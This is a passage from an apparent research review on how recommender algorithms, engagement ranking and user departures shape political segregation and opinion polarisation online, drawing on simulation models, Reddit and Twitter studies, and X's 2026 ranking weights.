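The same filter is much less effective when people are less tolerant. If θ is 0.3, agents leave when they have three or fewer similar contacts, so the filter would have to guarantee four, not two, to stop them leaving. With only two guaranteed, the formula above implies that a small lean would still grow by about 18 per cent a step, more than twice as fast as at θ = 0.1 with no filter.

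The result also assumes that departures would otherwise cascade, which might not happen if people react to disagreement more gradually. Suppose people's chance of leaving each month is a tenth of the share of members who disagree with them. In a forum of 100 people split 80 to 20, each of the 20 has an 8 per cent chance of leaving and each of the 80 has a 2 per cent chance. On average, 1.6 people leave from each camp. Departures then don't widen the gap between the camps, and newcomers from both camps dilute it. A cascade requires the chance of leaving to rise more steeply than the share of members who disagree. This is the online counterpart of the dispute about whether real households have strict thresholds.

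Törnberg cites a model by Pansanella and colleagues in which filtering also slowed segregation when people rewired their ties, so the effect doesn't depend only on his exit rule. It would be more general if it also held when people's limits varied, when their chance of leaving rose gradually, and when they could judge a community's make-up from votes or arguments that the filter didn't control. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that randomly varied how much like-minded content members of a mixed forum saw and recorded who left.

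### Do people leave forums where they don't fit in?

To check the model's main assumption, Törnberg studied r/MensRights, a Reddit forum about men's rights. Its early members held fairly varied views, but the forum became more uniform over time. He collected its comments from 2008 to 2015 and kept users who had commented at least five times and in at least two months. Software turned each user's comments for a month into a list of numbers representing their meaning. He measured how far each user was from that month's average, and counted users as having left if they posted nothing for the next six months.

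Users whose language was further from the average were more likely to leave. Each standard deviation of distance multiplied the odds of leaving by about 1.17, after adjusting for the year and how long the user had been a member. This would raise a 15 per cent chance of leaving to about 17 per cent. In the quarter of observations closest to the average, 13.5 per cent of users left, compared with 20.0 per cent in the furthest quarter.

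These figures fit the assumption, but they are weak evidence for a cascade. The most distant users left about one and a half times as often as the closest, whereas in the model, members of a 40 per cent minority leave almost 28 times as often as members of the majority. Linguistic distance is a crude measure of disagreement, so the true relationship could be steeper. As Törnberg points out, it also reflects topic and style. Some kinds of user may both write unusually and tend to leave. His regression doesn't adjust for how much people wrote, and someone who posted a single comment in a month might look unusual for that reason alone and might also be close to quitting.

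In another Reddit study, *All Who Wander*, Tan and Lee (2015) followed about 157,000 people who had each posted at least 50 times. Those who later stopped posting on Reddit had written more like the communities they posted in than those who stayed had. This doesn't contradict the r/MensRights result, because these people left the whole site and the study covered posts instead of comments. But it does make it risky to treat unusual language as a cause of leaving.

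Disapproval is a more direct sign of a poor fit. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) examined r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue against their opinions. People who left had a rate of downvoted comments 4.6 percentage points higher on r/ChangeMyView than in their home communities, while the difference for those who stayed was 0.8 points. The effect is small, and most people in both groups had no downvoted comments.

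Segregation also depends on where people go next. In interviews about gun forums on Reddit, *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) found that hostility pushed people out of opposing forums while like-minded ones attracted them. Most interviewees who had felt these pressures still wanted to discuss gun politics with the other side. Törnberg's agents cannot choose congenial communities, and he expects that segregation would be stronger if they could. In the forum of 80 and 20, for example, equal departures from each camp would no longer preserve the mix if all the newcomers came from the larger camp.

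Some people stay but stop talking. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of twelve political forums on Reddit and received 439 responses. When participants believed that most members disagreed with them, they kept quiet 72 per cent of the time. A researcher who looked only at posts would count a member who falls silent for good as having left.

Silence can have the same side effect as departure, because others see one fewer person who agrees with them. On r/politics, 59 per cent of the active members surveyed were liberal, but 74 per cent of the links posted there were. If everyone else formed a single camp, its members would make up 41 per cent of the forum but appear to make up only 26 per cent. In Törnberg's model with θ = 0.1, that difference would raise each member's chance of leaving on each turn from about 4 to 23 per cent. But a recommender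 can still reach silent members and may be able to show them that others share their views. Zhao and colleagues found that people were more willing to voice minority opinions in forums they saw as diverse.

### Sorting between platforms

People can also leave a platform. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem*, use the term "echo platform" for a platform whose users mostly share one outlook. They studied 117 million posts about the 2020 American election on nine platforms and scored users from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right) by the news sites they linked to. The variance of these scores was 0.16 on both Facebook and Twitter, but 0.06 on Gab and Parler and 0.04 on Scored, three smaller platforms with mostly right-wing users. Reddit's variance was also 0.04, but the data came only from the left-leaning r/politics, so it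 is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole.

Some of this sorting was involuntary. In June 2020, Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters with nearly 800,000 users. Many banned communities have regrouped on sites such as Scored. A ban can separate two camps without any cascade of departures, even if everyone involved would have tolerated a mixed platform.

In a follow-up, *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026), Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2024 elections. On X, formerly Twitter, the share of links to rated news sites that went to left and centre-left sites fell from 64 to 44 per cent. Bluesky, a newer rival, leaned strongly left. Together, the 2024 users of X and Bluesky looked much like Twitter's 2020 users in their political leanings.

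People changing their minds probably explains little of this. Among 6,786 people who posted on Twitter in both periods, 96 per cent of those on the left and 87 per cent of those on the right stayed on the same side. But Di Martino and colleagues make no strong causal claims. They did not follow individuals from one platform to another, and their 2024 sample from X was far smaller than the 2020 one.

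*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025), a study of about 207,000 academics on Twitter, provides more direct evidence on migration. Academics who took public positions on political topics, including affirmative action and how Twitter was run, were more likely to move to Bluesky. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) classified 75 per cent of Bluesky users who regularly shared links to rated sites as left-leaning, 18 per cent as centrist and 7 per cent as right-leaning.

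Surveys show less political sorting among ordinary users than among people who post. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2026) used national election surveys to estimate who was posting about politics. On Twitter in 2020, Democratic voters' share of this activity was about 56 percentage points larger than Republican voters'. By 2024, when the platform was called X, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 73 points. Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among X's users, but many of them posted much less while continuing to visit. The major platforms' user bases became more politically balanced overall, while smaller platforms as a group moved towards Democrats.

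Pew Research Center's surveys also show how quickly the balance on X can change. The table's figures for 2023 and 2025 come from *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025), and the latest figures come from Pew's survey of 5,511 adults between January and June 2026. The party figures for Bluesky come from *Okay, which of you are still using Facebook?*, an article about the 2025 survey. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

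| Platform | Year | Republicans who use it | Democrats who use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2023 | 20% | 26% |
| X | 2025 | 24% | 19% |
| X | 2026 | 20% | 19% |
| Bluesky | 2025 | 1% | 8% |
| Truth Social | 2026 | 7% | 1% |
| Facebook | 2026 | 74% | 68% |
| YouTube | 2026 | 84% | 86% |

Bluesky and Trump's platform, Truth Social, are clearly partisan, but each reaches only about 4 per cent of adults. X leaned Republican in 2025, but that lean had almost disappeared a year later. If platform sorting were a cascade like the one in Törnberg's model, X's Republican lean should have kept growing.

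### What a recommender cannot reach

A platform's recommender can only connect people who are on the platform. Suppose everyone has the same number of ties and the smaller camp makes up a share *m* of users. Every tie between the camps includes one person from the smaller camp, so such ties can make up at most 2*m* of all ties, even if members of the smaller camp have no ties to each other.

If the two parties were equally large, the survey figures would imply that about one in eight Truth Social users is a Democrat, and no recommender there could raise *x* above 25 per cent. Among Bluesky users who shared links, excluding centrists, the ceiling is about 18 per cent. Both ceilings are rough, and a few very popular accounts from the smaller camp could raise them. On X, Facebook and YouTube, where the parties are close to balanced, the ceiling hardly matters.

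A recommender could lower its own ceiling if its suggestions annoyed people into leaving. In an earlier example, increasing the proportion of cross-cutting suggestions from 50 to 80 per cent raised *x* from 14 to 40 per cent. Suppose this drove away equal numbers from both camps, and those who left formed just as many ties on platforms with only their own side. Across everyone's ties, *x* would still be higher than before unless more than 64 per cent of users left.

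One-sided departures do more damage. If 90 per cent of one camp left and nobody from the other did, the ceiling for those who stayed would be 18 per cent, however good the recommender was. This is a more serious obstacle than the one Blex and Yasseri describe, because rewiring ties on the platform cannot overcome it. Di Martino and colleagues likewise warn that efforts to reduce polarisation on one platform may achieve little if people can move to another.

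People who leave one platform often remain on others. Törnberg found that Americans used an average of 2.6 of the platforms covered by the 2024 election survey, barely fewer than in 2020. Someone who leaves X for Bluesky no longer sees X's recommendations, but may still have a Facebook account, and Facebook could suggest contacts from the other camp.

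## What changes when opinions shift along with ties?

If people can change their minds, a network may lack cross-cutting ties because everybody has come to agree. The value of keeping such ties then depends on how contact affects people's opinions. A recommender that maintains some ties between the camps can slowly close the gap in opinion if contact draws people together, but it widens the gap if contact pushes them apart.

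### Convert or cut the tie

The adaptive voter model is the simplest model that combines selection with influence. When two contacts disagree, one of them either adopts the other's opinion or replaces the tie. Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, simulated a version with 3,200 people who had four contacts each on average. There were 320 possible opinions, so about ten people held each one at the start. Each step picks a person at random, and then:

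- With probability *r*, the person moves one of their ties to a random person who shares their opinion.
- Otherwise, the person adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen contact.

Both moves tend to remove disagreement, so every run ends without any ties between people who disagree. The value of *r* determines how many opinions survive. If *r* is 1, nobody changes their mind, and the population splits into hundreds of small communities. If *r* is 0, nobody changes contacts, and most people end up with the same opinion. Holme and Newman found that the outcome switches at an *r* of about 0.46, below which a single opinion takes over a large part of the population.

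The cross-cutting share, *x*, ends at zero in both cases, so measuring division now also requires knowing how many opinions remain and how far apart they are.

*Graph fission in an evolving voter model* (Durrett et al., 2012) compares two ways of choosing a new contact when there are two opinions. If people always replace an opponent with someone who agrees with them, the critical value of *r* is the same whatever the minority's initial size. Above it, the minority keeps its original size but loses its ties to the majority, while below it the minority opinion almost dies out. If people instead pick the new contact from the whole network, the critical value depends on the minority's initial size. Below that value, the minority ends up as large as if the two camps had started out equal. So the choice of new contacts, which a recommender can influence, affects whether a minority opinion survives.

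A short calculation shows where such thresholds come from. Suppose that two camps are almost separate and everyone has *k* contacts. Someone with a single cross-cutting tie can replace it, which leaves one fewer. If they convert instead, that tie now joins two people who agree, but their other *k* − 1 contacts now disagree with them, so the number of cross-cutting ties rises by *k* − 2. The gains and losses balance when (1 − *r*)(*k* − 2) = *r*, or

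*r* = (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1).

*Separate or perish* (Kułakowski, Stojkow and colleagues, 2018) uses the same formula. If each person has four contacts, cross-cutting ties survive as long as people replace a contact in fewer than two-thirds of cases. With 100 contacts, the limit is 99 per cent. In a finite population, chance eventually removes the last cross-cutting tie anyway, but this takes longer in larger populations.

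People rarely change sides because of one disagreement online, so the true *r* may well be above 99 per cent. But those who change sides for other reasons also create cross-cutting ties if they keep their old friends. Take the strict assumptions under which complete separation is certain: people end 10 per cent of cross-cutting ties a month, and only ties between similar people replace them. Now let a share *c* of people change sides each month. Every tie has two ends, so about 2*c* of all ties switch between similar and cross-cutting, and *x* settles at

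*x* = 2*c*/(4*c* + μ_d),

where μ_d is again the rate at which cross-cutting ties end. If 2 per cent of people change sides each year, *x* settles at about 3 per cent instead of zero. That rate is roughly in line with how often Di Martino and colleagues' Twitter users switched sides between 2020 and 2024.

Kułakowski and colleagues found that coexistence in the voter model also breaks down if one camp is even slightly quicker than the other to replace contacts instead of converting. All cross-cutting ties then eventually vanish, either because the camps separate or because the camp whose members convert more readily dies out. Real camps probably differ in this way, since Democrats on Twitter blocked opponents more selectively than Republicans did. But this model leaves out random new ties and conversions for outside reasons, and a low, steady rate of either would keep *x* above zero.

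The result also depends on how people respond to several contacts at once. In *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, Min and San Miguel (2017) dropped the assumption that the pressure to change opinion is proportional to the number of contacts who disagree. For some parameter settings, both opinions then coexist in one connected network for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the population.

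### When only nearby views are persuasive

In the voter model, people either adopt another person's opinion completely or keep their own. Bounded-confidence models place opinions on a scale and let people move part of the way towards each other, but only if their views are within a set distance, called the confidence bound. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a bound of 0.3, people at 0.4 and 0.6 might both move to 0.5, while people at 0.2 and 0.6 would ignore each other. If people meet at random, the number of large opinion groups at the end is roughly 1 divided by twice the bound, rounded down, so a bound of 0.2 gives two groups.

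*Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) added a recommender that favours meetings between people with similar opinions. The chance of meeting someone whose opinion is *d* away is proportional to 1/*d*^γ, where γ is the strength of the bias. With γ = 1, a person is twice as likely to meet someone 0.1 away as someone 0.2 away. With a bound of 0.32, a population of 500 reached agreement without the bias but usually split into two groups when γ was 1.6.

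When the bound was above 0.4, the population always ended up agreeing, however strong the bias. But agreement took much longer with a stronger bias, because people who differ only slightly change their opinions little when they meet. At a bound of 0.4, Sîrbu and colleagues' approximate formula implies that raising γ from 1 to 1.5 makes the process take nearly 20 times as long. Their model has no network, so this result is about exposure, not ties.

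Sasahara, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers*, added ties that users can cut. Their main simulations had 100 users, 400 follows and opinions from −1 to 1. At each step, one user looks at the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow, and then:

1. The user's opinion moves part of the way towards the average of the messages within their confidence bound.
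2. The user reposts one of those messages or posts their own opinion.
3. With a certain probability, the user unfollows an account that showed them a message outside the bound and follows another account instead.

Sasahara and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the new account: at random, from accounts whose posts the user had seen reposted, or, to represent a recommender, from accounts that had recently posted something within the user's bound. All three produced about the same number of opinion groups, about equally far apart, but the groups formed more than twice as fast with the recommender. With a bound of 0.4, the network typically split into two groups with no ties between them. With a large enough bound, everyone converged on one opinion.

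The recommender made so little difference partly because users in this model unfollow an account only when it shows them something they disagree with. In the balance formula, *x* falls to zero when ties between similar people never end, even if people choose new contacts at random. Sasahara and colleagues conclude that echo chambers may be inevitable given how people use social media, but their simulations show this only for people who never unfollow anyone they agree with.

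They also compared the model with a real network of retweets about American politics from 2010. The real network was not completely split, so they stopped the simulation when it reached the same degree of segregation. The simulated network then resembled the real one in other ways, such as its share of closed triangles. This supports the model as a description of how sorting might proceed, but it can't show that the real network was heading for a complete split.

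Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, asked whether ties or opinions divide first. Each of their 500 users followed 15 accounts and also saw ten recommended posts at a time. The recommender chose posts at random, from people who shared many contacts with the user, or by similarity of opinion. The researchers measured how far ties had sorted by opinion, how far opinions had split into distinct groups, and which happened first.

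When opinions moved slowly compared with ties, the ties sorted first. Recommending similar opinions also made ties more likely to sort first when influence and rewiring were about equally strong. These networks still almost always ended in agreement as long as nobody reposted anything. A likely reason is that a "sorted" tie in this model can join people up to 0.45 apart on an opinion scale of length 2. People who follow only those fairly close to them can therefore form a chain from one end of the scale to the other, and opinions gradually converge along it.

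Once users could repost, many of the networks whose ties had sorted first ended up with lasting opinion groups. A user may agree with an account but dislike something it reposts, and so replace it with another account. In these networks, reposting raised the number of such replacements by 34 per cent. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen suggest that reposting also traps small groups of users at different points on the opinion scale before they can merge. So early sorting of ties does not always lead to a permanent split, and features other than the recommender can determine whether it does.

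### Suggestions based on shared contacts

A recommender can divide opinions even if it doesn't take them into account. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated a recommender that is more likely to connect people who have many contacts in common. This produced tightly knit groups, and opinions then diverged between them, although nobody in the simulation was trying to avoid disagreement. Santos et al. call these groups "inadvertent echo chambers".

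Dantas Franco and colleagues combined this rule with recommendations based on similar opinions. In their model, opinions fade slightly over time, while contacts keep renewing them:

next opinion = 0.99 × current opinion + 0.1 × the average of tanh(0.3 × contact's opinion).

The function tanh is S-shaped and levels off at 1 and −1, so an extreme contact has only limited influence. The outcomes measured were the spread of opinions, their average distance from neutral, and the number of disconnected parts of the network.

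Unless recommendations depended strongly on similarity, everyone ended up agreeing. But under the model's formula, an opinion that everybody shares settles about 9.95 from neutral, in one direction or the other, and the most extreme opinion allowed is 10. A recommender that prevents a split in this model can therefore leave the whole population at one extreme.

Strong recommendations by opinion produced two groups of about equal size with opposite views, while strong recommendations by shared contacts produced one large majority and many small opposing communities. Opinions were least extreme when the recommender gave opinion similarity somewhat more weight than shared contacts, and the number of shared contacts had only a weak effect on who was suggested.

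In the most moderate cases, suggestions depended only weakly on shared contacts. The chance of a suggestion rose with less than the 0.4th power of their number. Even at a power of 0.4, someone with 32 shared contacts is only about four times as likely to be suggested as someone with one. That is fairly close to suggesting people at random, so the benefit may come from the randomness rather than the shared contacts. A small share of random suggestions might work just as well.

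Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, studied friend-of-a-friend recommendations in the adaptive voter model. They simulated 100 people, half starting with each of two opinions. People who replaced a tie could choose anyone who agreed with them in one version, but only a friend of a friend who agreed in the other. With frequent rewiring, the first version usually split the network into two large groups, while the second left many small groups and some people with no contacts.

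The friend-of-a-friend rule also increased polarisation, but Veider and colleagues count a network as more polarised when the two opinions are closer to equal in number, so part of the increase reflects minority opinions surviving more often. Both rules connect people only to those who agree with them, so the comparison tests the effect of searching nearby instead of everywhere, not the effect of a politically neutral friend-of-a-friend recommender. The networks were also sparse, with four contacts per person in the main results, and the number of separate groups fell as people had more contacts.

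Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet (2021), in *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization*, started their simulations from real Twitter networks and let each person's opinions move towards those of their contacts. Some of the simulated recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it.

### Does rewiring outpace influence?

Contacts need time to influence each other, and Steglich (2018) argued in *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail* that online networks may change too fast for that. If people can replace contacts quickly, and software helps them find similar ones, their choice of contacts matters more than any influence those contacts have afterwards.

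Steglich based his simulations on 245 pupils from one school, who were 12 or 13 when the original study began. The pupils had named up to six friends and reported how much they smoked, and he converted their smoking reports to a four-point scale. From two surveys a year apart, he estimated how often pupils changed friends, how strongly they preferred friends with similar smoking habits and how much friends influenced each other.

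Steglich then varied the first two of these estimates and left influence unchanged. The speed of network change ranged from zero to three times the observed rate of about 14 opportunities per pupil to change a friendship during the period. The preference for similar friends ranged from zero to twice the observed strength. He ran 50 simulations for each of the 16 combinations and measured how similar friends' smoking habits were at the end.

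At the observed strength of pupils' preference for similar friends, the speed at which friendships changed made almost no difference to how alike friends were. Faster change made friends more alike if the preference was stronger than this, and less alike if it was weaker, because pupils then swapped friends they had come to resemble for more varied ones. A recommender would therefore do more harm by strengthening people's preference for similar contacts, or more good by weakening it, in a network where ties change quickly.

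Steglich suggests that people may have developed this balance in ordinary social life. That is a lot to infer from one school and four levels of preference, and smoking among 13-year-olds may not spread between friends the way political opinions do. His second set of simulations supports the claim about influence more firmly. He fixed the smoking habits of the most popular 15 per cent of pupils and measured how far the others followed them. The popular pupils had the most influence when friendships never changed, and less as friendships changed faster or the preference for similar friends grew.

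In 2016, Henry, Mitsche and Prałat extended the model in which people cut ties out of aversion, so that people also become more like their contacts. They proved that in large networks a very small amount of this influence can overcome segregation, even if people strongly prefer similar contacts.

The two results can both be right, because Steglich simulated a limited period and Henry, Mitsche and Prałat considered the long run. Suppose there are two equal camps, a share *x* of each person's contacts is in the other camp, and each person moves 1 per cent of the way towards the average opinion of their contacts every month. Each camp then moves 0.01*x* of the way across the gap, so the gap shrinks by a fraction 0.02*x* a month.

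Under the strict assumptions, with opinions no longer changing for outside reasons, *x* starts at 0.5 and falls by a tenth each month. Its monthly values total 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5, so the gap shrinks by only about 0.02 × 5, or 10 per cent, before the camps lose contact, and the remaining 90 per cent is permanent. If a platform converts 1 per cent of similar ties into cross-cutting ones each month, *x* settles at 9 per cent and the gap keeps closing, but it takes nearly 30 years to halve. Influence can therefore eventually close the gap wherever some cross-cutting ties survive, but still change very little in the time that matters to a platform or an electorate.

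### What if contact pushes people apart?

The cases so far assume that contact brings opinions closer or leaves them unchanged. In models with negative influence, also called repulsion, people who meet someone with very different opinions shift their own further away. In the calculation above, cross-cutting ties would then widen the gap by 0.02*x* a month, instead of narrowing it, for as long as they last.

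The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from an experiment that Bail and colleagues published in 2018. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, commentators and media organisations from the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

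This is good evidence that a stream of messages from the other side can backfire for some people. It is weaker evidence about cross-cutting ties, because the messages came from an automated account that passed on the views of prominent partisans, not from a friend or colleague. A recommender that introduced ordinary users to each other would create a different kind of contact.

Later experiments also suggest that repulsion is less common than many models assume. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock gave people information that contradicted their political views and found no evidence of a backlash. People's views generally shifted slightly in the direction of the information or stayed the same. This does not refute Bail and colleagues' result, because reading a piece of evidence in a survey differs from seeing partisan tweets for a month. But it makes it unsafe to assume that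 contact with the other side usually repels people.

Opinions can also move apart without repulsion. *Differentiation without Distancing* describes a theory in which people influence each other by exchanging arguments. Those who talk mostly to their own side keep hearing new reasons for what they already believe and become more extreme. A recommender that separates the camps would worsen polarisation if it happens this way, but reduce it if repulsion is the cause. The review *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites research by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that the effect of personalisation depends largely on the assumed model of opinion change.

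People may also respond differently to contact with the other side. Santos and colleagues simulated a population in which such contact drew some people closer and drove others away. Connecting people who shared few contacts still made opinions more moderate, but this can't hold for every mixture. In the simple calculation, if repulsion is as strong as attraction, the gap starts to widen once more than half the people move away.

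### More contact or different contact?

A recommender usually changes both how much people see and whose posts they see. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in a simulation whose 100 users were language models. Each agent had a degree of stubbornness and an opinion between −1 and 1 on a topic such as remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and every agent that received it decided whether to change its opinion.

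The researchers compared a network without recommendations with four recommenders. Two of these added permanent ties, and two showed individual posts to extra people. One recommender of each kind favoured agents with many shared contacts, and the other also factored in similarity of opinion. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

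But the recommenders also caused agents to receive many more posts. The researchers stopped each run once it had delivered as many posts as the network without recommendations, which took 113 steps on average. At that point, polarisation was between 0.68 and 0.72. The largest increase shrank from 0.12 to 0.08, and the smallest from 0.05 to 0.04, so some of the apparent effect came from more contact. With only ten runs per condition and a lot of variation between them, the remaining differences are uncertain.

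Both comparisons are useful. Users of a real platform see more posts when it recommends more, so the total effect includes the extra exposure. But replacing one recommender with another that shows as many posts would change only the part of the effect that depends on who is recommended.

The simulation should not count as evidence about how people respond to opponents. After reading a message from the other side, the agents moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the language model. They also became more extreme in 18 to 23 per cent of cases after reading more moderate messages from their own side, so part of this tendency is not a reaction to opponents. When a post was neutral, 53 per cent of disagreeing agents moved towards its author, compared with 27 per cent when it ended with a dismissive remark. Experiments could test whether people react the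 same way, for example by using a recommender that selects for civility as well as political difference.

### When would more cross-cutting ties reduce division?

The two-camp calculation can show how much the direction of influence matters. In the table, people again end 10 per cent of cross-cutting ties a month, and the gap in opinion starts at 100. Each month, contact with the other camp moves people either 1 per cent of the way towards it or 1 per cent further away.

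| Similar ties converted each month | Gap after five years if contact attracts | Gap after five years if contact repels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 110 |
| 1% | 83 | 120 |
| 5% | 65 | 152 |

Rewiring raises *x* by the same amount in both columns, so a platform that tracked only its users' ties would judge the recommender equally successful in both cases. A stronger recommender magnifies whatever effect contact has. If contact repels people, fragmentation limits the damage, because the camps stop provoking each other without ties between them.

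The table assumes that everyone can be influenced by anyone in the other camp. If people listen only to views within a certain distance of their own, called a confidence bound, more cross-cutting ties may achieve nothing, and it matters which opponents the recommender picks. Suppose the bound is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. A user at 0.3 would ignore someone at −0.5 and might soon unfollow them, but could be persuaded by someone at −0.05, who is also on the other side. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen likewise propose recommending varied posts within users' bounds, at an early stage and with less prominence for reposts. But a user at 0.8 has nobody on the other side within the bound, so a recommender could influence them only through people on their own side who had already moved towards the middle.

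## What does a ranking system that learns from engagement do to the mix of ties?

An engagement ranker can move the mix in either direction. If people react more to posts from their own camp, the ranker shows them fewer and fewer posts from the other one, and friendly ties between the camps become rarer. If they react more to opponents' posts, for example by arguing, it shows them more of those posts, but friendly ties need not become more common. Audits of Twitter found some evidence of both patterns, but they measured what users saw, and the effect on whom people follow is much less certain.

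### How the loop works

An engagement ranker repeats four steps:

1. It predicts how likely a user is to like, answer, share or linger on each available post.
2. It puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top of the feed.
3. The platform records how the user reacts.
4. The ranker learns from these reactions and makes new predictions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that people are more inclined to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. The accounts they follow then supply many of the posts the ranker can choose from.

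Schelling's model has no ranking system, since his agents look for places themselves. Blex and Yasseri's model includes a platform, but it converts a fixed share of ties whatever users do. An engagement ranker's bias comes from users' reactions and changes when those reactions change, so nobody has to choose it.

### A small example

Suppose half the posts in a user's feed come from the user's own camp (similar posts) and half from the other camp (cross-cutting posts). The ranker divides each new feed in proportion to the engagement each kind drew in the last one. If the user engages with 10 per cent of similar posts and 8 per cent of cross-cutting ones, a feed of 100 posts produces 5 reactions to similar posts and 4 to cross-cutting ones. Cross-cutting posts then make up about 44 per cent of the next feed.

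Each round multiplies the ratio of cross-cutting to similar posts by 8/10. After ten rounds the ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so cross-cutting posts fill about 10 per cent of the feed. If hostile reactions raise engagement with cross-cutting posts to 12 per cent, each round multiplies the ratio by 12/10, and after ten rounds they fill about 86 per cent of the feed.

| Rounds | Cross-cutting share of the feed if they draw 8% engagement | If they draw 12% |
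|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 25% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 | 1% | 97% |

The platform gains little from showing fewer cross-cutting posts. When their share of the feed falls from half to a tenth, overall engagement rises only from 9 to 9.8 per cent.

The feed in the example becomes extreme because the engagement rates are fixed. In practice, people may tire of hearing the same views. Suppose engagement with similar posts drops by 0.1 percentage points for each extra percentage point of the feed they fill. It then falls to 8 per cent when they fill 70 per cent of the feed, and the mix settles at 30 per cent cross-cutting posts. A platform can also reserve a tenth of the feed and always split it evenly between the camps. The cross-cutting share then settles at 20 per cent in the example's first case and 77 per cent in its second.

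### From the feed to ties

Suppose that people follow only accounts whose posts appear in their feeds. The cross-cutting share of the feed then replaces *s*, the share of suggestions that cross camps, in the earlier formula for a link recommender. The ratio of cross-cutting to similar ties is again the ratio of cross-cutting to similar posts in the feed, divided by *w*, which measures how strongly people favour their own camp in forming and keeping ties. With *w* = 6, the cross-cutting share of ties, *x*, is 14 per cent for an evenly mixed feed and less than 2 per cent for a feed with 10 per cent cross-cutting posts.

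In the hostile case, a feed with 86 per cent cross-cutting posts would raise *x* to about 51 per cent if *w* stayed at 6. But people who reply to a post in anger are probably less likely to follow its author. If *w* rose to about 37, *x* would still be 14 per cent, so users could see far more of the other side than before without forming more friendly ties with it.

The loop does the most damage when existing ties also determine what people see. In the extreme case, the feed mirrors a user's ties, so *s* always equals *x*. If *w* is 6, the formula then keeps pulling the ratio of cross-cutting to similar ties towards a sixth of its current value, and *x* falls to zero. An engagement ranker could therefore help produce the complete separation that Blex and Yasseri predicted but did not prove. If the platform split a tenth of the slots evenly between the camps and the rest mirrored existing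 ties, *x* would settle at about 1 per cent, or about 6 per cent if it split half of them evenly.

### What do platforms rank by in 2026?

The most detailed public information comes from X, which released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In notes to a later release, X (2026) explains that the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts from other accounts that match the user's past engagement. A model based on Grok, the language model from X's sister company xAI, then predicts the probability of 15 actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, blocking the author and marking a post as "not interested". The score of a post is

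score = sum of (weight × predicted probability) over all the actions.

Actions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights. X says it has removed every hand-written rule about what makes a post relevant, so the model has to learn relevance from what users do. If people engage along political lines, the model can learn that pattern without anyone labeling users by political camp.

One of the actions the system predicts is following the author, which creates a tie. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported that in July X also began boosting replies from accounts the reader follows. Existing ties therefore have more influence on which side of a conversation people see.

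The weights largely determine whether hostility helps a post. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from late 2026, the X user Mick puts a like at 0.708 points, a reply between people who follow each other at 20, and "not interested" at −55.72. By these figures, a 10 per cent chance of a like adds 0.07 points, and a chance of about 1 in 800 that the user marks the post "not interested" would cancel that. A cross-cutting post that provokes many replies could therefore rise or sink, depending on how many other people are likely to mark it "not interested".

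Mick also describes labels that stop posts that bait replies from earning points for predicted replies, but could not confirm that X had switched this on. The numbers soon go out of date. The penalty for "not interested" was −43.2 in August, but platforms often adjust their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted after an earlier release in 2023.

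Other platforms use similar predictions. Milli and colleagues cite a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. At a workshop they describe, experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms also predict how users would answer surveys about individual posts. Engagement still matters most, partly because users answer few surveys.

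### Whose posts draw more engagement?

The example leaves open whether people engage more with similar posts or with cross-cutting ones. Evidence about hostility does not answer this. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden examined 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted words that referred to each political side, such as "left-wing" or the name of a well-known Republican. For each additional word about the opposing side, the odds of a share or retweet were about 67 per cent higher. Such words also predicted many more "angry" reactions on Facebook.

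These posts were about opponents, not by them. Rathje and colleagues did not observe who shared them, but politicians tend to have partisan followings, so much of the engagement probably came from the politicians' own side. When a Democrat shares a Democratic senator's attack on Republicans, the ranker learns to show more posts from Democrats. The feed can then fill with posts about the other side while posts by the other side disappear.

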